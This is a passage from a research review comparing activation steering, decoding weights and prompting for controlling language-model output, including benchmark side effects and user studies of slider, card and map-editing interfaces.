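Results on other tasks were mixed. For personality traits such as sycophancy, Heyman and Vandeputte compared the methods at equal coherence, so that steering couldn't score higher by producing extreme but incoherent text. Their steering method scored 83.9 out of 100 on Qwen2.5-7B, against 71.6 for prompting, but led by only about one point on two Llama models.

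Prompting was often better than steering for instructions about format. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of them when they were in the prompt and at most 71.9% under steering alone. Some of these instructions contain a number, as in "Ensure that your response is in 3 sections", and a single vector for "sections" doesn't specify the 3. For other formats, training the vector barely brought its effect closer to the prompt's, which suggests that one direction isn't enough to represent them.

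Models followed format instructions best when direct steering was combined with the instruction in the prompt. With both, one version of the steering method raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

### Side effects that the text doesn't show

AxBench only detects damage that is visible in the answer. A vector for formality might also make the model worse at arithmetic, or more likely to help with a dangerous request, and a fluency score wouldn't reveal either. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects by running 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, with 15 measures that cover knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules.

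They compared the steered and unsteered models' scores on each measure of side effects, and ran every adjustable method at a range of strengths. A method tested at only one strength can look safe because it has little effect at that strength, or powerful because nobody measured its side effects.

On both models, any steering method that got more of the concept into the text than prompting also caused more side effects. Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method, for example, raised the concept score on Gemma-2-9B by 1.30 points, but the other measures worsened by an average of 0.12 on a common scale.

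This is consistent with that method's win on AxBench, which counts only lost fluency and relevance as side effects. The method expresses the concept more strongly but has greater side effects, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the use. A novelist may accept worse arithmetic for a livelier voice. An overseer who uses a vector to make a model more cautious would first want to know whether it also changes how the model responds to jailbreaks. The ranking could also change if the measures that Yang and colleagues combined into one figure were weighted differently.

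Turning up the strength generally increased both the concept and the side effects. Trained vectors had better trade-offs between the two than vectors computed by averaging. This is a drawback for slider tools that make a new vector in seconds by averaging a few examples.

Earlier work had found parts of this pattern. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the reliability of steering vectors, by Tan and colleagues, as evidence that results vary with the individual example and the prompt. Anthropic published a case study of feature steering and social biases the same year. Later papers cite it, among other sources, as evidence that steering towards one concept can change others and that stronger steering weakens some of the model's abilities.

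Yang and colleagues further tested the methods' reliability on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, with English as the reference. The target concept often still appeared, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent. A developer who checks only whether the slider produces the right trait in Spanish could therefore miss the drop in quality. The methods also differed sharply in how many training examples they needed.

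### Why one direction carries several traits

Side effects arise partly because a model has limited room to keep concepts separate. A list of a thousand numbers has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a language model has to represent far more concepts than that. Jørgensen and Hansen worked with autoencoders that list about 131,000 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B, where the activations are only a few thousand numbers long. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, models represent concepts as directions that partly overlap, so changing one concept can also change others.

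In a simplified example with two numbers, suppose formality lies along (1, 0) and apology along (0.6, 0.8). To make an email less formal, the software adds −2 times the formality direction, which is (−2, 0). Multiplying this by the apology direction entry by entry and adding the results gives the email's movement along the apology direction: −2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = −1.2. The email also becomes less apologetic, by 60% as much as it becomes less formal, although nobody moved a slider for apology.

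The developer can avoid this by steering along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to apology. But each unit of that direction contains only 0.8 units of formality, so she has to move 2.5 units to change formality by the same 2 units, and the larger push may disturb something else. With thousands of overlapping concepts, she can't find a useful direction that avoids them all.

Poorly matched examples are another cause, besides overlap. If the informal emails used to build a vector are also shorter, the vector captures length as well as informality. A third cause is constant strength, which makes the vector act on every token, including those where the trait doesn't belong. Developers can choose better examples, and Heyman and Vandeputte's method varies the strength, but neither remedy addresses overlap, because the activations still have limited room.

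### How far a slider can go

Bo and colleagues measured how far they could turn up the steering strength on their five open models. They steered answers to 30 real questions about topics such as restaurants, recipes and gifts, for example towards budget or luxury, at strengths from −30 to 30. They calculated the effect as the answer's similarity to Yelp reviews of expensive places minus its similarity to reviews of cheap ones.

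To detect garbled text they used *perplexity*, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable, and divided the effect by the increase in perplexity:

normalised effect = (effect at strength α − effect at 0) / (perplexity at α / perplexity at 0)

If steering adds 0.2 to the effect and doubles the perplexity, the normalised effect is 0.1. If a stronger setting adds 0.3 but makes the perplexity six times as high, the normalised effect drops to 0.05, because the rise in perplexity outweighs the larger effect.

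The normalised effect changed almost linearly with the strength, as a slider requires, from about −30 to 30 for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and from about −10 to 10 for Qwen2.5-7B and a 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM model. Outside these ranges, quality fell faster than the preference grew. The tests stopped at 30, so the range may be somewhat wider for the first three models. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are about the same size, so a developer can't infer the range from model size.

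Even moderate steering makes answers worse. In AxBench, answers became steadily less relevant to the instruction as the strength increased, for every steering method. At the earlier layers, the concept itself also began to fade past a certain strength. The ends of a working range mark only where the damage becomes unacceptable to whoever sets them.

The result also depends on what people type, not just on where they set the slider. Bo and colleagues added sentences to the questions, some agreeing with the steering and some clashing with it. When they steered a model towards budget options and asked it for luxury camping supplies, it listed fairly ordinary tents. They see this as useful, since a person on a low income who wants to treat herself should still get suggestions she can afford.

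However, the added sentence made a significant difference on the cost dimension for only one of the five models, Gemma-2-9B. With the other four, a user who typed a request for luxury might have seen little change without knowing that a slider was the reason. Steering two preferences at once, one for cuisine and one for children or adults, worked roughly as expected on Mistral-7B, though the range of effects was slightly smaller at high strengths.

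### Decoding weights, step by step

To apply a decoding weight, Zhang and colleagues' software runs the model twice for each token, once with a phrase such as "Be formal" in the prompt and once without it. If a token has probability p0 without the phrase and p1 with it, the software computes

log p = log p0 + λ(log p1 − log p0)

where λ is the decoding weight. Subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing the probabilities, so the bracket records how many times likelier the phrase makes the token.

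Suppose "Dear" has a probability of 0.1 without the phrase and 0.2 with it. The phrase doubles the probability, so the formula gives 0.1 × 2^λ. At λ = 0 this is 0.1, as if nobody had typed the phrase. At λ = 1 it is 0.2, the same as ordinary prompting. At λ = 2 it is 0.4.

The formula also changes the other tokens, and the results no longer add up to one, so the software has to rescale them. Assume the phrase lowers all other tokens in the same proportion, from 0.9 in total to 0.8. At λ = 2 their total is 0.9 × (8/9)², or about 0.71, and "Dear" ends up with 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.71) = 0.36. Zhang and colleagues' slider has seven positions, from λ = 0 to λ = 3:

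| Slider position | λ | "Dear" before rescaling | "Dear" after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Ordinary prompting corresponds to position 3, so there is more room above it than below. Each step multiplies the odds of "Dear" by 1.5.

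The weight has no effect on choices that the phrase doesn't affect. When the email reaches the day of the meeting, "Tuesday" is presumably as probable with "Be formal" as without it, so its probability stays the same at every slider position. Raising the temperature would change it. This method takes more computing time. With several such sliders, the software adds up their terms and needs one run of the model for each phrase plus two more, so three sliders take five runs per token. It can do these runs in parallel to limit the delay.

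### Does the text follow the number?

Zhang and colleagues also ran one of the few tests of whether a control can set how strongly a style attribute shows. They had the open model Qwen3-8B write at seven levels of intensity, using 35 style attributes and 100 writing requests that people had sent to chatbots. They set the level either with the decoding weight or in the prompt, as in "formality: 2/7". A language model then rated how strongly each text showed the attribute, from 1 to 7.

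A calibrated control raises the rating by one point per level, a slope of 1. The mean slope was 0.61 for the decoding weight and 0.32 for the number in the prompt. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised the rating by about 3.7 points with the weight and 1.9 points with the number, out of a possible 6.

The AI judge's ratings are only a rough guide. Three of the researchers rated 126 of the texts, and their agreement with the judge was moderate (κ = 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random errors by the judge would mostly average out over thousands of texts, but a consistent bias, such as mistaking exclamation marks for enthusiasm, would not. A second AI judge gave similar slopes (0.576 and 0.306), so the results are less likely to reflect a quirk of one judge, but the two judges could share a bias.

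The results also varied widely between attributes. For "tense", the slope rose from 0.10 with the number to 0.99 with the weight, which is almost perfect. For "friendly", it fell from 0.34 to 0.10, and for "generous" from 0.31 to slightly below zero, so turning the slider up did nothing or made the text a little less generous. In all, the weight did no better than the number on five of the 35 attributes, including "agreeable" and "warmth". A designer who tested only "tense" therefore couldn't assume that a slider for "friendly" would work.

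Combining controls made them weaker. According to the second judge, the weight's slope was above 0.7 with one or two attributes at a time but fell to 0.43 with three. The slope for the number in the prompt also fell, from 0.45 with one attribute to 0.26 with three.

These results are also hard to apply to the slider itself. The test spread its seven levels over weights from −10 to 10, which puts them 3.33 apart. The effect grew until about λ = 3.33 and then levelled off, and Zhang and colleagues sensibly ended their slider at 3, so the whole slider fits between two neighbouring levels of the test. The slopes show that the weight has a stronger effect than a number in the prompt, but not that the slider's seven positions are evenly spaced in their effect.

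Zhang and colleagues also tested the tool's highlights, which mark words that a slider encouraged (green) or discouraged (red). When they moved a slider, the probability of a highlighted word changed in the predicted direction 81.4% of the time, against 67.2% for words without a highlight. Green highlights were right 85.1% of the time and red ones only 58.1%, so a user can rely on the green ones more. The highlights were also specific to their slider. When the researchers moved a different one, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.8%.

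### Sliders that nobody asked for

All the controls so far start from a trait that someone has named. DimSteer, Mallavarapu and Gu's writing tool, also finds directions without one. It generates 30 drafts from the user's prompt and uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the drafts' activations differ most. A second model compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and names the slider for that direction.

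The DimSteer paper cites an earlier test, also by Mallavarapu and Gu, of how well such directions match what people want. Eight people wrote 245 requests for style changes across 20 prompts, and the researchers compared these with the two strongest directions for each prompt. They found that 72.8% of the directions matched something people had asked for (precision), and that the directions covered 43.6% of what people had asked for (recall).

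The low recall isn't surprising, since each prompt had about twelve requests but only two sliders. The figures also depend on how similar in meaning a label and a request must be to count as a match. In a separate check of the labels, raters judged the drafts at the two ends of a slider to be accurate to its name in 75.6% of ratings.

The method finds only what varies between drafts, so it misses any fault they all share, and better labels can't fix this. If the model apologises to Ms Okafor equally in all 30 versions, no slider for apology appears, even though the manager may want to change it. She would then have to name the missing control herself.

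### Small models and strong ones

Nearly all of these results come from small open models. Zhang and colleagues used one with 8 billion parameters, and DimSteer runs on one with 4 billion. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* extended the AxBench comparison to models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* extended it to one with 32 billion, using 100 concepts. The strongest models of 2026 are closed, so outsiders cannot run these tests on them.

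Prompting seems to gain more from model size than steering does. In AxBench, the prompting score rose from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while ReFT-r1 did no better on the larger model. Heyman and Vandeputte's method did improve with size, but its lead over prompting shrank from 0.14 to 0.05. Two models from one family can't establish a trend. Still, the best models now follow written instructions far better than Gemma-2 did in 2024, and a steering method that narrowly beats prompting on a model that follows instructions poorly may well lose on one that follows them well.

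The same uncertainty applies to the simplest kind of slider, which writes a number into the prompt. Its slope of 0.32 describes how Qwen3-8B responds to prompts like "formality: 2/7". A stronger model might follow the number much more closely, which would let a product offer a well-calibrated slider without access to activations or probabilities. A developer could check this by repeating the prompt-based half of Zhang and colleagues' test on a closed model, since that half requires only text.

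## Experiments with people: adjusting a text by slider or by prompt

A slider may change a model's output as intended and still not bring a person closer to what she wants. Three research teams tested this in 2026. In each study, the same people used both adjustable controls and plain prompts, in varying order, and the same open model wrote the text for both methods. The teams used different measures of success: closeness to a target text, closeness to a preference, and time and effort.

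### Reproducing a target text

Zhang and colleagues asked 12 people who used chatbots daily for writing to reproduce finished texts. Each person did two tasks, writing an email in one and an explanation in the other. Each task had three target versions that stated the same facts in different ways, such as a formal bullet-point plan for a manager. Participants matched the first version, then revised their text to match the second and the third. They used an ordinary chat window for one task and the researchers' tool for the other. They had 15 minutes per task and could not edit the output by hand.

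The tool turned phrases in the prompt into controls. "Funny" became a slider, "3 paragraphs" a number with buttons to raise or lower it, "add a table" a switch, and the intended audience a drop-down list. Qwen3-8B wrote the text in both conditions.

Because the targets were fixed, the researchers could check each text against a right answer, which studies of writing usually lack. Each version had four preferences to meet, and raters who did not know which interface had produced a text gave it one point for each preference it met. Texts made with the tool averaged 3.61 points and those made by chat 3.31. If everyone finished all three versions, participants met 130 of 144 preferences with the tool and 119 with chat. The p-value was 0.036, so a difference at least this large would appear in about 4% of such experiments if the interfaces were equally good. The gain is modest, partly because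 chat users already met 83% of the preferences.

Sliders made up 52% of the controls that participants created but accounted for 86% of the changes to control settings. People moved each slider 2.4 times on average and changed each of the other controls about 0.4 times. They seem to have used sliders for gradual refinement and set the other controls once. The 86% excludes changes that people typed, so it doesn't show that they preferred sliders to words. Five of the 12 participants went back to typing when no control covered what they wanted.

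In the interviews, one participant described asking the chat for a text about half as long and getting one a fifth as long, which they could correct only with vague adverbs. But sliders had to be learned, and another participant first moved them to the maximum to see what the range meant. Eight of the 12 participants preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks, while 11 preferred the tool when style mattered.

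### Matching a preference stated beforehand

Bo and colleagues used no target text. They asked 14 people to rate their own preferences from 1 to 10, for example between budget and luxury, and then to plan gifts, a holiday, a restaurant meal and some recipes with a chatbot running on Gemma-2-9B. Each conversation lasted about five minutes and used a different interface:

- **Prompts alone:** participants typed whatever they wanted the chatbot to take into account.
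- **Slider:** they could also set the steering strength from −100 to 100 at any time.
- **Calibration:** before the conversation, they chose between pairs of answers written at different strengths, and the software moved the strength towards their choices over two or three rounds.
- **Learning:** the software adjusted the strength itself when someone typed a complaint such as "too expensive".

The researchers then measured how far the answers leaned each way by comparing them with Yelp reviews, as they had in their tests on models. They correlated these measurements with the participants' ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the answers followed the ratings perfectly, and 0 would mean the two had no linear relationship.

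| Interface | Correlation of answers with stated preference | Correlation of answers with steering strength |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | 0.11 | none applied |
| Slider | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Calibration | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Learning | 0.26 | 0.40 |

Calibration matched people's preferences best, but the calibrated strength was almost unrelated to the answers. One participant's calibration ended at −75, near the budget end. The suggestions disappointed them, so they kept typing requests for reputable or designer options. At least part of the match therefore came from typing, which makes the poor result for prompts alone harder to explain. With so few people, some of these differences may be due to chance.

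The paper's significance levels make the evidence look stronger than it is. It gives p < 0.001 for the slider's correlation of 0.46, but 14 independent conversations with that correlation would give a p-value of about 0.10. The analysis appears to count every turn as a separate observation, although turns in the same conversation tend to resemble each other. The p-values also compare each correlation with zero, not with the result for prompts.

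The comparison also favoured the slider because its labels, "budget" and "luxury", named the preference that the researchers measured, while a person typing into an empty box may never mention money. A chatbot that opened with "How much would you like to spend?" would have been a stronger baseline. Bo and colleagues call their baseline relatively weak and recommend larger studies.

Participants' ratings of satisfaction, perceived control and likelihood of using the interfaces again did not differ significantly between interfaces. Participants expected all three steered chatbots to remember their preferences better, but this was not tested because nobody returned for a later session.

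Individuals had strong preferences that the averages don't show. When rating how likely they were to use each method, six people rated the slider highest, five learning and three calibration. Nobody rated prompts alone highest, which would happen only about 2% of the time if all four were equally likely to come top and there were no ties. Satisfaction was significantly higher with each person's favourite than with the baseline, but choosing the best of three ratings for each person raises the average even when the ratings vary at random.

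In the interviews, some participants said control was extremely important to them, while others were glad to let the software work out their preferences, so a single average for the slider can't describe both groups well. One person felt judged when the chatbot displayed what it had inferred.

### Faster revisions with less effort

Mallavarapu and Gu tested DimSteer with 16 people, who revised five drafts with sliders and the same five with prompts. One draft described a night market, one described a thunderstorm, two were workplace messages, and participants chose the subject of the last. DimSteer offered up to three sliders per draft, with names such as "Vividness" or "Urgency". Both interfaces ran on Qwen3.5-4B and had a view that marked changes. The researchers told participants to rely on the sliders when using DimSteer, although the full tool also accepts prompts.

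| Measure | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Median number of changes per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Median mental demand (1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Median effort (1 to 7) | 6 | 2 |
| Median frustration (1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Median perceived success (1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |

All 16 people were faster with sliders, even though they typically made more changes. But they judged their own success, and no independent rater compared the texts. Sliders may also have saved time partly because people with only three sliders soon run out of things to adjust, whereas they can keep requesting changes in a prompt box.

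The results are also unusually uniform for a study of writing. Tasks took 3.0 to 3.5 minutes with sliders and 5.3 to 6.2 minutes with prompts, and the highest rating of mental demand for sliders was below the lowest for prompts. Another team should repeat the study before designers rely on the size of the effect.

All 16 participants agreed that they wanted to adjust the qualities the sliders offered, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. This is the most direct evidence so far that controls can help people recognise wishes they would not have thought of themselves. However, participants answered after seeing the sliders, when it is hard to know what they would have thought of without them.

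Participants' comments beforehand suggest that the sliders helped in more than one way. One participant wanted "more seriousness" in a message and later recognised "Formality" as the right word for it, but could have typed the request. Another wanted a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, could not think how to describe this, and found it in a slider called "Dissonance". An empty prompt box would have helped the second participant much less.

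### Fifteen seconds per move

DimSteer took about 15 seconds to respond to each slider movement, much slower than the instant feedback of direct manipulation. A typical task took 4.5 movements and about 67 seconds of waiting, a third of the total time.

Prompting was slow as well. First drafts took about 12 seconds on average. If revisions took as long, 3.5 prompts cost about 41 seconds of waiting. Subtracting the waiting time gives a rough estimate of how long people spent reading, deciding and acting:

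| | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Total time per task | 343 seconds | 193 seconds |
| Waiting | 41 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Everything else | 302 seconds | 126 seconds |
| Everything else, per change | 86 seconds | 28 seconds |

The sliders saved time despite the longer waits, because each change took much less thought and typing. The tool built by Zhang and colleagues also lacked immediate feedback, since users had to press a button to generate a new text after moving a slider. Sliders can evidently reduce effort without instant feedback.

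The delay may still matter for exploration. People made only four or five slider movements per task, so nobody was sweeping a slider through its range to watch the text change, as FilmFinder users could with films. A faster tool might have led people to versions they never saw. Neither team varied the delay, so their studies can't test this.

DimSteer did meet another of the theory's requirements, that users be able to undo their changes. It stored every draft, so a participant who moved a slider back to an earlier position got the earlier text again without waiting. Reliable undo may have made up for some of the delay in seeing a change.

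### Controls without sliders

Two other projects used buttons and text fields instead of sliders. In *Dynamic Prompt Middleware*, Drosos, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied people who wanted an AI system to explain something, such as a spreadsheet formula, a piece of Python code or a long passage about climate change. Sixteen office workers and other professionals used two versions of a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo. One always showed the same options, including the length of the answer and the reader's expertise. In the other, a language model generated options for each request. For a formula, these might include applying it or finding out why it wasn't working.

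Participants found the generated options more effective than the fixed ones for controlling the answers (6.44 against 5.81 out of 7) and felt less need for further control (2.75 against 4.44). They did not report significantly greater success or better understanding of the concepts, and the fixed options seem to have worked better for one task, explaining Python code. The researchers left out a plain chat condition because people in an earlier survey had said they wanted more control. Without one, the results can't show that either version works better than prompting.

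The interviews also contain some evidence against sliders. A few participants asked for finer controls, such as a slider for the number of examples, but many expected to struggle to tell neighbouring positions apart or predict their effects, and found a few distinct buttons easier. The buttons had side effects too, as changing the expertise setting altered the number of examples. One participant saw no difference between "beginner" and "intermediate" until they also asked for a longer answer. Microsoft's *Promptions helps make AI prompting more precise with dynamic UI controls* introduces an open-source framework that developers can use to build such controls.

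In *PromptCanvas*, Amin, Kühle and colleagues (2026) tested a writing tool that gives each aspect of a text its own card. Each card has a title, such as "Three Pigs' Names", and a value in words. The user can write both or ask for suggestions, arrange the cards on a large canvas, and have the model rewrite the text to match all the cards.

Eighteen people wrote emails and short stories with PromptCanvas and with a chat interface, both running on GPT-4o. On a questionnaire about support for creative work, PromptCanvas averaged 82 out of 100 and the chat interface 62. Another 18 people compared PromptCanvas with Wordcraft, a story-writing tool with menus for continuing or rewriting passages, and scored them 83 and 56. Participants also felt more in control of the result with PromptCanvas (5.94 against 4.28 out of 7), but their sense of authorship was not significantly stronger.

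Ten people from the first group later used PromptCanvas in their own work for two weeks and gave it an average score of 80. They had no other tool to compare it with, but the score suggests that its appeal did not wear off within days. Not everyone preferred PromptCanvas. One participant could not tell which parts of the text had changed, and another liked that Wordcraft changed only the selected sentence.

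### Less effort is not the same as more control

After the DimSteer study, Mallavarapu and Gu asked participants to choose between the two interfaces on several counts:

| Question | Sliders | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Which required less effort? | 14 | 2 |
| Which do you prefer overall? | 11 | 5 |
| Which made you feel more in control? | 9 | 7 |
| Which would you use for your own writing? | 8 | 8 |

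Effort is the work a person puts into each available change, while control depends on whether she can make the changes she wants and whether they have the effects she expects. Participants who preferred prompts made a similar point, and one valued "the freedom to explain what exactly I want".

Several participants asked for a tool that combined sliders with prompts, so the even split doesn't mean that half of them would reject sliders in such a tool. The sample is also too small to show that people in general are evenly divided. With 16 participants, a split has to reach at least 13 to 3 to be statistically significant, and an 8 to 8 split is compatible with anything from about a quarter to three-quarters of similar users choosing sliders.

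Perceived control rose in some of the other studies. Participants rated it 6.25 out of 7 with the tool built by Zhang and colleagues and 4.08 with chat, and PromptCanvas also scored well. Both tools let people create a control for almost anything they could describe. Perceived control did not reliably rise with DimSteer's discovered sliders or with the single preset dimension that Bo and colleagues offered for each task. Participants in the study by Bo and colleagues could also type, so the lack of a prompt box can't be the whole reason. People may feel in control when they can choose what to adjust, and only find adjustment easier when someone else has chosen for them. The studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a hypothesis.

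Feeling in control can also be misleading. One participant compared the calibration step to an eye test that narrows down to the right prescription, but across the group the calibrated strengths were almost unrelated to the answers. A person overseeing an AI system could similarly trust a setting that has had little effect.

People checked for side effects when the tool gave them a way to. While using sliders, 13 of DimSteer's 16 users opened the view that marks changes, and nine kept it open throughout. Users agreed only weakly that the sliders changed nothing beyond what their labels described (median rating 4.5 out of 7). In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a participant used the tool's highlights to discover a conflict between two of their instructions, to emphasise contributions and to be factually accurate. But none of the teams planted an unwanted change to test whether participants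 would notice it.

### Small samples, small models and favourable tasks

Each comparison had 12 to 18 participants, most of whom used AI tools regularly. This should have favored prompting, because they were used to writing prompts but had only a few minutes to practice with the new controls. Novelty and politeness may have favored the controls, because participants knew the tool was new and often spoke to the people who had built it. It is not known how far these biases cancel out.

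The models in the three slider studies were also small. DimSteer's users needed three or four prompts per task, and a stronger model that understood "slightly less formal" the first time would have saved them some of that work. Weak models can't explain all of the advantage over chat, since PromptCanvas beat chat when both ran on GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026, so the advantage may have shrunk since.

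The tasks suited adjustable controls because most concerned tone, vividness, price or format, which a designer can easily label in advance. Zhang and colleagues based their target texts on the same list of common preferences they had used to design their controls. Participants did not have to express exceptions or conditions, for which prompts should work best, so these studies can't show how often sliders would work better than prompts in everyday work.

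Most of the outcomes are also people's opinions of their own experience. Only Zhang and colleagues had raters check the texts against a known goal, and their tool's lead was much smaller on that check than in the questionnaires. The questionnaires alone would therefore greatly overstate how much the writing improved.

### Is it the slider, the label or the comparison?

The new interfaces changed several things at once. They added sliders and named qualities a person might want to change, and some also made versions easier to compare.

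| Comparison | Added sliders | Added labels or suggestions | Added ways to compare versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, against chat | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.61 against 3.31 preferences met |
| Bo and colleagues, slider against prompts | Yes | Yes | No | Correlation of 0.46 against 0.11 |
| Mallavarapu and Gu, against prompts | Yes | Yes | No, both marked changes | 3.2 against 5.7 minutes |
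| Amin and colleagues, against chat | No | Yes | Partly, through a history of drafts | 82 against 62 for creative support |

Labels and suggestions are the most likely shared cause of these advantages, because they are the only addition common to all four comparisons. A better view of the changes can't explain why DimSteer was faster, since both of its interfaces showed changes the same way, and sliders can't explain the advantage of PromptCanvas, which has none. But no team removed the labels and suggestions from its interface to test their effect, so none of the studies can prove that they were the cause.

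People who tried the tool built by Zhang and colleagues, which displayed every draft as a point on a branching map, saw more improvement over chat in judging the results than in saying what they wanted. The tool's largest advantage in the ratings was for comparing versions (6.58 against 3.08). Its advantage was smaller for steering the output (5.92 against 4.00) and not statistically significant for conveying preferences (6.00 against 4.75). The tool also used GPT-5.3, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, to enrich short prompts and suggest options, help that chat users did not have. All 12 participants valued the enriched prompts.

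In a small additional test, Mallavarapu and Gu showed eight new participants the labels without sliders. For each of four writing tasks, participants saw two sets of three labels, one from DimSteer and one from GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial chatbot that had simply been asked for useful controls. They preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 choices. They found individual labels from the two sources about equally useful (81% and 84%), but DimSteer's were more often both useful and unexpected (29% against 17%).

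An ordinary chatbot can thus suggest labels that people find useful without access to a model's activations. A company with a closed model could show such labels beside the prompt box and add the user's choice to the prompt. It would lose some of the surprising suggestions and, judging by the tests on Qwen3-8B, set the amount somewhat less accurately.

An experiment with four groups could separate the causes. All of them would use the same model and the same view of changes:

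| | No suggested labels | Suggested labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Typed requests** | Ordinary prompting | Prompting beside a list of labels |
| **Sliders** | Sliders that people name themselves | Sliders with suggested names |

If people who typed beside a list of labels did as well as those with labelled sliders, the slider would add little. The participant whose text shrank to a fifth of its length suggests that sliders would keep an advantage whenever the amount of change matters. To detect that advantage, the researchers would need targets that differ only in degree, such as two emails with the same content and slightly different formality, and raters who could tell them apart.

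## Experiments with people: editing maps, code and images by hand or by description

Maps, drawings and programs have parts that a person can point to, so direct manipulation should help more with these than with qualities like the formality of an email. Most of the experiments support this. In one of them, though, prompts were clearly faster, probably because of how the researchers set the tasks.

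### Rebuilding newspaper maps

The most detailed comparison is in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (Ziegler, Cao and colleagues, 2026). All 18 participants worked with geographic data, and two-thirds were professional data journalists. Half had years of experience with JavaScript, the programming language behind most interactive web maps. The other half had little, though many were expert cartographers.

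Each participant rebuilt three maps from *The Washington Post*, one with each of three tools, in at most 30 minutes per map. They worked from a picture of each map and the data used to make it.

- **Controls:** cartokit, a map editor in which people pick the map type, the data column, the colours and so on from menus and fields, while the software writes the JavaScript.
- **Controls and prompts:** the same editor with a prompt box connected to GPT-5.
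- **Prompts:** GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, also running on GPT-5. Participants asked it for code and copied the code into an online editor to see the map.

| | Controls | Controls and prompts | Prompts (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the map | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Median time | 5 min 17 s | 7 min 11 s | over 30 min |
| Mean workload (0 to 20) | 4.3 | 4.9 | 10.0 |

Six of the nine people who failed with Copilot gave up before their time ran out.

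Adding a prompt box to the controls did not clearly make people faster. Comparing each person's times with and without it gives a median slowdown of 4 minutes 23 seconds, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about two minutes faster to seven and a half minutes slower, so the study can't show that the prompt box slowed people down.

People hardly used prompts. Participants also spent ten minutes with each tool making any map they liked. Over both tasks, they made 2,946 edits in the version with controls and prompts, and only 181 of these (6.14%) came from prompts. They typed 55 prompts, which produced an average of 3.3 edits each. If every edit by hand counts as one action, prompts were 2% of all actions.

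### One list of permitted edits

The combined version of cartokit turns a prompt into settings, whereas many sliders for text turn a setting into words and add them to the prompt.

Every click in cartokit produces a small structured edit, such as "set the layer type to choropleth" (a map that shades each area by a value). The software has a fixed list of the kinds of edit it accepts, which Ziegler and colleagues call an *edit language*. The finished program is the starting program with all the edits applied in order:

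program = edit n ( … edit 2 ( edit 1 ( starting program ) ) )

Suppose someone asks the system to show the Democratic vote share by precinct in political colours. GPT-5 translates this into four edits from the same list, which set the layer type, the data column, how values are grouped into bands, and a red-to-blue colour scheme. A technique called *constrained decoding* keeps the model to the list by blocking any token that would lead to an invalid edit. For example, a colour has to be a valid six-character code, and a data column has to exist.

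From then on, the software treats the model's edits like the user's clicks. The map redraws, the menus show the new settings, and the user can undo the edits one at a time. Each edit updates the program and the map together, and Ziegler and colleagues proved that the two always match, so no prompt can leave the user with a broken map. If the model could rewrite the program freely, it might add code that no menu corresponds to, and the controls would gradually stop working.

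The drawback is that the model couldn't carry out an analysis that the list of edits didn't cover. Several participants typed ambitious requests that they assumed the menus couldn't handle, such as combining two datasets by location.

### When people chose to type

Fourteen of the 18 participants started with the controls and mostly turned to prompts for work that would have been tedious by hand. Setting the thresholds of a colour scale by hand took six to nine entries, and one participant instead asked the model for steps of ten percentage points moving away from zero. Others styled one layer by hand and asked the model to give a second layer the same look. Hutchins and colleagues had already identified such repetition as a drawback of direct manipulation.

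A few people typed because they were stuck. One wanted to colour power plants by their source of energy but couldn't find that column, because the menu listed only numeric ones. She asked how to show the power source, and the model made the three necessary edits. The participant who struggled most with the controls, however, typed nothing during that task and said afterwards that they weren't sure how to word a prompt.

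The 6.14% also reflects the faults of this prompt box and the participants' experience. Ten participants stopped using the box after it returned an error or took too long, some after a single failure. All 18 had experience with mapping or drawing software, but only 11 had ever used a language model for programming. The figure could be much higher with a faster, more reliable model and a different group of people.

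### How much of the gap is due to Copilot?

The gap between 18 finishers with Cartokit and nine with Copilot doesn't show that clicking is better than describing, because the two tools differ in much more than that. Cartokit was built for maps and can't produce a program that fails to run. Copilot is a general assistant that had to write the whole program, sometimes over 600 lines, and more than half the participants at some point got code that displayed nothing. Copilot users also had to move the code to another window to see what it did.

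A fourth group using cartokit with the prompt box and no controls would have separated the effect of prompting from the effect of the tool. Without that group, the firmest findings are those from within cartokit, where prompting brought no measurable gain and people mostly ignored the prompt box. The difference between the two prompting conditions can't be due to the model, since both used GPT-5.

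The controls may have helped people write prompts. Four of the less experienced programmers finished a map with Copilot, and three of them had used cartokit beforehand. One expert's first prompt to Copilot named the map type, the data column, the colour and the bands in almost the order cartokit's menus had presented them. The sample is too small to prove much, but these results are consistent with labelled controls teaching users what they can ask for and what it is called.

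### DirectGPT: pointing while prompting

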